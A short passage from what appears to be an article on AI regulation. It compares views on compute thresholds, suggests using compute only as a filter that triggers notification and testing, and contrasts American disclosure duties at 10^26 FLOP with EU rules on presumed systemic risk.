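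The two sides differ less on remedies than their titles suggest. Cohere accepts that compute thresholds have some merit but wants other criteria to complement them. Transformer would consider counting reinforcement learning and inference compute, or covering any model with capabilities similar to those above the threshold, which it admits is "a bit of a fudge".

Developers would also have less reason to avoid a threshold if regulators used compute only as a filter. A developer that crossed the threshold would have to notify officials and run some tests, many of which it might have run anyway, and heavier duties would follow only if the results were worrying. Under the current American laws, a large developer that trains its first model above 10^26 FLOP must write and publish a safety framework, whatever its tests show. The European rules are formally closer to a filter, because a provider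 can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, but the full duties apply unless the Commission agrees.
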